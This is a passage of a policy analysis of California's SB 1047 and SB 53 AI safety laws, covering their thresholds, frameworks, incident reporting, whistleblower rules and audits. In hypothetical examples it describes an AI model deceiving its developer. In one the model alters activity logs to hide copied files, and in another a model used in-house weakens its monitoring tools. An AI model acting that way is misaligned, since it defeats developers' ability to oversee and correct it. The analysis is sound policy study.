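Under the enrolled bill, an incident would have been reportable if it raised the risk of mass casualties, $500 million of damage or comparably grave harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The first draft had made the theft of a model's weights reportable whenever the model had no positive safety determination. The enrolled bill would have let a developer leave such a theft unreported if it thought the model too weak to make a disaster of that kind more likely. The new definition also dropped the word "unsafe", which CalChamber had criticised as undefined.

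Fines stayed at up to 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, but these percentages now applied to the market price of the computing power used in training, not to all non-labour development costs. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill voided contracts that shifted liability onto customers. Employees of covered developers could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the state, even from a model below the threshold. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough power to train a covered model.

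The provisions on fine-tuning left a gap. The bill made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, but a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it. If someone spent a few thousand dollars training a copy to stop refusing harmful requests, that copy was, on a literal reading, neither a covered model nor a derivative. The original developer still had some responsibility, because its testing procedure had to address later modifications, and a court might have found that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

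### What remained of a safety case

Under the enrolled bill, a developer could acknowledge that its model was capable of enabling a critical harm and still release it, on the grounds that its safeguards kept the risk reasonable. The positive safety determination had ruled out that argument.

To release a model lawfully, a developer had to believe that the remaining risk was not unreasonable, and the officer who signed the statement of compliance implied as much. But the bill never required the developer to write down why. The closest requirement was the estimate of how the protocol might fail, which was kept from the first draft and which developers could now send to the state up to 30 days after release.

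What remained was a duty of care, a published plan and an auditor, but no written finding that the model was acceptably safe.

### The final votes

The AI industry was divided over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, argued for it in the press. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that two former OpenAI employees accused the company of opposing requirements it mostly claimed to meet already. OpenAI rejected their account. Eight of California's 52 members of Congress wrote in a joint letter that the bill posed risks to the state's economy and had "very little public safety benefit".

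*AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), from the business group CalChamber, promoted an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors. Encina predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave, and warned of uncertain liability for start-ups. By late August that warning was hard to reconcile with the bill's text, because a company below the $100 million and $10 million thresholds had no duties as a developer.

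The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and Fortune (2024) reported that evening that the vote was 41 to 9. The Senate agreed to the amended text the next day, and the bill went to Newsom on 9 September, according to LegiScan.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but he accepted much of the case for regulation. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. CalChamber had argued in April that the issue belonged at the federal level. Newsom told those who shared this view that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

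Newsom's main objection was to the way the bill determined which models to regulate. He thought the central question was whether to regulate based on the cost and computing power behind a model or on a system's actual risks. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and that could change with the technology.

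Newsom's objection that SB 1047 regulated by size was partly right. Size determined which developers had duties, but some of those duties depended on risk. Developers had to choose safeguards appropriate to the danger, and the ban on release applied only where the risk was unreasonable. A developer could have released a large model that could do nothing more dangerous than draft emails, but it would still have needed the protocol, the shutdown capability, the yearly audit and the signed statement. Before June, the limited duty exemption would have let the developer avoid most of these requirements by showing that its model was not dangerous. The Assembly committee removed that exemption, so Newsom's objection applied more strongly to the bill he vetoed than to the one Wiener introduced.

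Supporters also disputed the word "stringent". Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Doing so was probably a modest burden for a company spending $100 million on one model's computing power, but the audits and the threat of damages went beyond his summary.

Newsom's preference for regulating AI by how it is used suits harms that depend on the setting, such as a faulty loan decision or a leak of medical records. It is poorly suited to the harms SB 1047 addressed. A person may ask a general chatbot for help with a pathogen from an ordinary account, outside any high-risk environment, and a thief can misuse stolen weights before the developer has deployed the model. For these harms, a model's capability is a better guide to the danger than its intended purpose.

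Newsom's objection about smaller models was stronger. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, which partly answers his call for adaptability, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost floor. The bill would therefore not have covered a cheap model specialised in virology, however strong the evidence that it was dangerous. Assembly staff had acknowledged in June that the legislature might have to revisit that figure. Still, this gap was a reason to extend the bill to smaller models, and Newsom did not explain why it justified having no such rules for the largest models in the meantime. Senator Wiener's office made a related complaint, that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough.

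Newsom's call for evidence is also an argument for SB 1047. He pointed to the risk analyses that state agencies were performing and to the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. The bill would have produced more evidence for such work, because developers would have had to keep records that allowed their tests to be repeated and open those records to auditors. Without the bill, Wiener said in his reply, companies' safety commitments remained voluntary and unenforceable. Newsom instead asked a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune (2024) described as a vocal opponent of SB 1047, to propose new guardrails.

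## How California turned to disclosure in 2025: the expert report and the audit clause that was removed

After the veto, California stopped trying to forbid the release of dangerous models and instead required developers to disclose how they manage the risks. The change followed an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, published in June 2025. Wiener then expanded SB 53, a smaller bill already before the legislature, to carry out the report's recommendations. For about seven weeks that summer, the bill also required annual independent audits. Legislators removed that requirement in September, and Newsom then signed the bill.

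### The Working Group and its recommendations

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models wrote the report. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. They took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June.

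The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report at length in their July analysis of SB 53. Four of its recommendations shaped the bill:

- Developers should disclose the risks of their models, the safeguards they use, and how the safeguards relate to the risks.
- People with no commercial ties to a developer should also assess its models.
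- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.
- Legislators should consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers in good faith, even where the company has broken no law.

The group thought disclosure was useful but not enough, because a developer can disclose only what it knows, and no developer fully understands its own technology. There could be thousands of outside assessors, with more varied backgrounds and less reason to play down a problem.

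The expert report also describes disclosing safety cases as valuable, since these show how developers justify their decisions. It includes a warning that people might read test results, "potentially undesirably", as assurances of safety.

### Why the group put evidence first

Newsom called for evidence, but evidence about new dangers may come too late. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, calls this a dilemma because early safeguards may prove useless, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared.

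The Working Group proposed making companies produce the evidence. AI developers know the most about what their models can do, and a legislature that cannot see their tests has little basis for choosing between safeguards. Incident reports would add information about what goes wrong after release. The group called such reporting a first step towards using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation.

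The expert report supported the argument with examples from two older industries. Tobacco companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. Energy companies ran simulations that predicted lasting harm. The group thought independent assessment could have led governments to act sooner.

These examples are a good argument for compulsory disclosure but a weaker one for delaying safeguards, because delay caused much of the harm in both industries. Disclosure would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

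### SB 53 becomes a disclosure bill

SB 53 had been before the legislature since January. In the spring it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to none on 28 May (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025), before it contained any of the disclosure duties.

Wiener added disclosure requirements to his bill on 8 July. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published the next day, he credited the Working Group's recommendations. Developers above the compute threshold would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general.

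On 16 July the Assembly committee strengthened the bill with Wiener's agreement. Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous and tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one. The committee also added the audits. Its staff noted that New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, and called that requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two bills.

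### What the auditors would have checked

From 1 January 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and identified any places where the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance.

The second task mattered because a vague promise is hard to break. Suppose a company promised "further biological testing where appropriate" and then did none. An auditor could not have called this a breach, but would have had to report that the promise was too vague to check.

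The clause would have required the developer to give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and the audit team to have expertise in both corporate compliance and foundation model safety. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have had to send a summary to the attorney general. The state would have kept the summary out of public records and used it in an anonymised annual report. An auditor who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000.

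The committee's staff justified the audits partly by the need for a profession that could judge whether developers use appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. But the clause they drafted did not require auditors to make that judgement. It was also narrower than the audit in SB 1047, which covered more than the developer's own plan.

The late start was a response to comments on the Working Group's draft. Commenters had objected that there were few qualified evaluators, that there were no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The staff replied that governments can help create a market that serves the public, and that four years would give the market for evaluators time to grow.

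### What the September text dropped

The amended text of 5 September had no audit clause. In its analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the clause's removal among more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill. The table shows the main differences between the two versions.

| Provision | July committee version | 5 September text |
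|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Reasons for deploying a model | Published with each new model | Not required |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to Cal OES |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model first crossing the developer's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable on that ground alone |
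| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Some of the September changes made the bill stricter. The July version had exempted every developer with revenue of $100 million or less, but the September version required smaller frontier developers to publish a short transparency report and to report incidents. It also stated that a large developer must comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty for minor errors rose, although the highest penalty in the bill fell. Under the July version, a company that unknowingly published a document late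 would have had 30 days to correct a first violation and then faced a penalty of at most $10,000. The September version removed the correction period and put all violations under the $1 million limit, with the amount depending on severity.

Removing the requirement to publish reasons may have mattered as much for assurance of safety as removing the audits. The July version would have required a developer to publish its reasons for deploying each model, how it reached the decision, and the limitations of the assessments it relied on. The developer would also have had to explain why its evidence supported its results. No other version of SB 53 came as close to requiring a safety case. The bill's sponsors had traced the requirement to the Working Group's writing on safety cases. The Senate's staff reprinted that explanation on 12 September, a week after the requirement was removed.

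### The reasons given for removing the audits

The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the September changes were made "to address opposition concerns". They did not say who had objected to the audits or on what grounds.

The opponents' letters do not fill this gap. CalChamber and its allies first wrote to the committee on 12 July, before the audit clause existed. In their September letter, as the committee published it, they asked for many changes but did not argue against audits. The only specific concern on record was a shortage of qualified auditors, which the 2030 start date had been meant to address.

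*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill as a whole to lobbying by the technology industry. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could return under California's next governor. This might mean that Newsom had resisted them, but Wiener is not reported as saying so, and Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing later that year.

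The new text was published late, a week before the Assembly voted, which left little time for debate. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on it. The Assembly passed it on 12 September by 45 votes to 7.

### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. They argued that the bill required large companies to do little more than they already did voluntarily, and required nothing of small companies.

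The committee listed Anthropic as a supporter in September but not in July. Anthropic told the committee that it preferred federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. SB 53 would hold every large developer to practices that Anthropic and several competitors already followed. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The concern about competition is a plausible argument for making voluntary practices binding, although a company that already complies also gains when the law imposes the same costs on its rivals.

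*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed the bill and reversed its position in 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Meta registered a position with the Assembly committee in July or September 2025.

Two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright. Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that planning for speculative misuse would burden start-ups. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which SB 53 did not contain by July.

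CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They raised several objections:

- Publishing cybersecurity practices in detail would help attackers, much as a bank would help robbers by posting the location of its cameras online.
- A developer should not answer for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.
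- A $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.
- The bill regulated large companies when it should have regulated risky models, whoever built them.

Legislators partly met the first objection by asking for less detail in the published plans. The Working Group's position supported the coalition's last objection, as the group had cautioned against generic tests of a developer's size and used DeepSeek as its example. The September amendments nonetheless raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

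Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. According to Future of Privacy Forum, he presented the law in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states and said California could shape "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

### How much of the report became law

In July the Assembly committee's staff wrote that SB 53 incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the Working Group. By September they wrote, more accurately, that it incorporated "some" of them.

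SB 53 follows the report most closely on incident reporting, where it combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public. But the group had pointed to other industries in which governments learn from near misses as well as actual harm. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt and none of the law's other grounds for reporting applies.

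Legislators closed a gap in whistleblower protection that the group had identified. Previously, an employee who revealed that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have had no protection, because the company had broken no law. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its framework violates the law, so covered employees who report the failure are now protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that reduced the number of people covered. The committee's staff noted that contractors had lost protection, including outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

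The law differs most from the report in how it determines which developers are covered. The group wanted thresholds that officials could easily update, and thought training compute worked best as a simple first filter for developers who might need closer scrutiny. SB 53 uses compute to decide who is covered, adds the kind of revenue test the group had warned against, and requires new legislation to change the thresholds.

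Transparency requirements remained in a reduced form. Large developers must publish their plans and summarise their risk assessments, but they do not have to publish the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision to deploy.

The final law largely omits the Working Group's recommendation on independent assessment, and the July audits would have met only part of it. The Working Group wanted outsiders who had no contract with the developer to look for dangers in the models themselves. Under the July clause, an auditor hired by the developer would have checked whether it complied with its own plan. The final law requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to summarise how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not require the developer to use any.

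## What SB 53 requires of developers

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report certain incidents to the state. The law sets no minimum level of safety for the plan, so it works mainly by holding companies to their own promises.

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers' main duties are in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and the whistleblower rules begin at section 1107 of the Labor Code.

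### Which developers have which duties

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so some duties can begin before the model is finished. The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
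| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments for in-house use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about following the framework | No | Yes |
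| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The revenue test can leave a powerful developer with only the lighter duties. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a framework, unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue.

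### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which counts only harm from a single incident. If a model carried out a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the $1 billion threshold for property damage.

The risk can arise from a model's development, storage or use as well as its release, so the definition can apply to a model that no customer has used. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

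The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) links the definition to the Working Group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The exclusion for publicly accessible information fits that advice and is drafted more carefully than the one the committee wrote for SB 1047. Under SB 53, the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous instructions.

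### The published framework

A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
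5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and determining when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
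10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must address every item, but it decides what to say about each. For example, it could write that it hires outside testers only when its own staff see a need. It could also set one or several thresholds for dangerous capabilities, at whatever levels it chooses.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a weaker safeguard up to a month after the company adopted it.

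SB 53 does not make clear which version of a framework binds a developer between the day it changes the framework and the day it publishes the change. Suppose a developer drops a promised test on 1 March, releases a model without that test on 10 March, and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The attorney general could argue that the previously published framework still applied on 10 March. The developer could reply that the law allowed it 30 days to publish the change.

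A developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, must keep the unredacted text for five years. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers to get them.

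### The transparency report for each model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must contain:

- the developer's website address;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
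- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A smaller frontier developer need not publish more than this, and none of it shows whether the model is dangerous. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a new model.

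These summaries need only cover assessments that the developer conducted under its framework. If the framework provides for tests of biological knowledge but not of autonomous hacking, the report can omit hacking. The report can also give results without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep records that would allow the tests to be repeated, but SB 53 does not mention test records.

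Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so a launch limited to a few business customers still requires a report. Giving the model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The developer may publish the report when it releases the model, so nobody outside the company gets a chance to object beforehand.

### Risks from models used inside the company

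A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. For example, a company might let an unreleased model write much of its software, and the model might weaken the tools staff use to monitor it. The Assembly committee's staff cited this kind of danger as a reason to add a duty that applies before release.

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models every three months. The developer may instead set another "reasonable" schedule without the office's approval, as long as it tells Cal OES in writing.

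This clause requires a summary of any assessment but does not itself require an assessment. The developer must describe its approach to risk from in-house use in its framework and then follow that approach. If the framework provides for one assessment a year, Cal OES may receive little information in the other quarters.

Developers submit the summaries through an online portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under California's Public Records Act. Confidentiality makes sense because the summaries may describe weaknesses in a company's security.

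But SB 53 has no clear provision for acting on what the summaries reveal. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause permitting this does not mention the summaries. If a developer reported that its most capable model was tampering with the developer's monitoring tools, Cal OES would have no power under SB 53 to order the developer to stop using the model.

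### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
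4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. Suppose a model repairing its developer's code alters the activity logs so that staff cannot see which files it copied. The developer would not have to report this if it happened in a test designed to tempt the model into deceiving its overseers. During ordinary work, the developer would have to decide whether it demonstrated a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, and report it only if it did. Deceiving a customer would not count, because the deception must be aimed at the developer.

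Developers must report stolen weights or loss of control if even one person is injured, but not if the only harm is financial. If a thief used stolen weights to take $10 million from bank accounts and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the theft of the weights. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called the law's reporting threshold high. In September 2026, after attacks by AI agents, including the one on Hugging Face, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

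The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. The committee's staff explained that the police can respond faster than Cal OES, and that the developer would still have 15 days to report to the office.

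Both reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may never have to report. The law's main protection against this is that large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but smaller frontier developers don't have to write one.

A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved in-house use. The developer can amend the report if it learns more. The public can also report incidents, but Cal OES may choose whether to review those reports. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

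Federal incident reporting could eventually replace the state's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then choose to comply with the federal requirements instead, and breaking them would also violate SB 53. They need not include reporting to California, so the state might no longer receive incident reports directly. This option doesn't apply to the framework or the transparency report.

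### Whistleblower rights

Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside an AI company, so the state depends on employees to report when it breaks its commitments. SB 53's special whistleblower protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

A covered employee may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, a list that does not include journalists.

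A frontier developer may not punish an employee for such a disclosure or use a contract or company rule to prevent one. It must also notify covered employees of their rights. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, the company need not share that report with the director.

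An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. The employee must first show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, the court can order the company to stop retaliating. In deciding whether to do so, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

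SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. A sales manager who learns that her company skipped a promised safety test can rely on that statute, even though SB 53's own whistleblower protections don't cover her. Winshell called SB 53's protections an illusion because late amendments narrowed them. That criticism is too strong for employees who report a breach of the law. It is fairer when a company is doing something dangerous but lawful, because SB 53 doesn't protect an employee outside the safety team who reports the danger, or any contractor who does.

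### How the law makes promises binding

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause, under which a court can fine a large developer for any of four failures:

- not publishing or submitting a required document that complies with the law;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
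- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not complying with its own framework.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to add certain filters before releasing any model that passes its threshold for helping with biological weapons. Its tests then show that a new model has passed the threshold. The company can add the filters, withhold the model, or change the framework and publicly justify the change. If it releases the model without adding the filters or changing the framework, it has broken its framework and can be fined. If it announces that the model stayed below the threshold, it has also made a false statement.

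SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. This prohibition is not limited to the required documents, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they have followed their frameworks.

A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere executive could still break the law by repeating a safety claim that nobody had checked. An honest forecast that proved wrong would be easier to defend.

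The fine for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. That limit is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company skipped the same promised test for five models, the attorney general could claim five violations, while the company could argue that it committed only one.

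Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so neither a person injured by a model nor a rival company can use the penalty clause. The clause provides only for fines, whereas SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous release. SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so the attorney general may still be able to seek a court order under those laws.

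The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. A smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would violate SB 53, but the act sets no fine for doing so. The attorney general would need to rely on another law, such as the state's Unfair Competition Law. Employees can still sue smaller developers for retaliation.

### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a company could say, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

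That example may go slightly too far. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and courts must interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. The attorney general could argue that a page announcing that the company does nothing is not a framework, because it contains no protocols. But the Assembly committee's staff read the bill much as ARI did, writing that developers had only to explain "whether and how" they deal with these risks. Even if a court rejected an empty framework, a company could probably comply by adopting a few modest tests and safeguards.

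The law also does not require a developer to conclude that its model is safe. A company could truthfully report that its tests had found a serious risk without explaining why it released the model anyway.

Such a release could be lawful, because SB 53 does not prohibit the deployment of dangerous models. ARI objected that a developer that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no legal duty to reduce it, which is true unless the developer has promised in its framework to act. A company that commits to withdrawing a model above a certain threshold must do so, but a competitor that made no such promise can keep selling an equally dangerous model. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care a legal duty.

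SB 53 does not provide for routine verification either. Legislators dropped the audit clause before the final vote, and the Act gives Cal OES no power to inspect developers or run its own tests. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

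ARI predicted that, without mandatory outside checks, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This is plausible because many breaches would not be visible to the public. If a company promised 200 hours of testing and did 50, an outsider who read only a summary of the results might not notice.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* reaches a similar judgement by scoring the law against ten principles for governing AI. It rates the law's provisions "partial" on security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" on five principles including safety and accountability, and absent on data stewardship and explainability. The safety score is low because the law contains no ban on deployment, and the accountability score reflects the lack of compulsory audits. According to the analysis, SB 1047 would have scored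 better on both.

Some of these scores have little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, the law lost marks for not addressing intellectual property rights in training data, which was never its purpose. Large developers must disclose test results as well as plans, and the state can fine them for departing from those plans, so the Stanford analysis also goes too far when it concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The objections about deployment and audits are stronger because the statute's text directly supports them.

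### The case for enforceable promises

Supporters of SB 53 respond that published commitments constrain developers because breaking them is illegal. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and argues that the law holds developers to their safety commitments. If legislators had fixed a list of tests in 2025, some might already be out of date. Under SB 53, a company can revise its framework as testing improves, but it must publicly explain the changes.

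ARI acknowledges that SB 53 makes companies legally accountable for their commitments and calls it a good first step. Its paper argued against using SB 53 as a national standard, partly because Congress might take years to correct an outdated federal law. That objection applies less in California, where the legislature can amend the state's law much sooner.

Penalising companies for breaking their promises may encourage them to make vaguer ones, since specific promises carry more legal risk. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this because researchers, customers and employees can compare them and criticise the weakest, though they cannot force a company to promise more.

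Another defence of SB 53 is that it produces evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this argument. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the Working Group that inspired SB 53 and has since moved to Anthropic. Like the Working Group, the report calls for companies to supply the evidence. Companies would design their own safeguards, and government bodies would verify their claims.

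SB 53 does much more for the trust half of that approach than for verification. The state receives information that companies have selected and summarised, and has no routine way to compare it with their underlying records. If a company never runs a test, the law produces no evidence about the danger the test would have revealed. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should go beyond the law by strengthening outside evaluation and making sure the state learns enough about serious incidents.

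The state was moving towards the critics' position by late 2026. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations also included a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, which SB 53 gives no official.

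## New York's RAISE Act: from a bar on unsafe release to a disclosure law

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred the largest AI developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. The version she signed on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops this ban. It copies most of SB 53 but shortens its deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office that can write further rules.

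### The bill of June 2025

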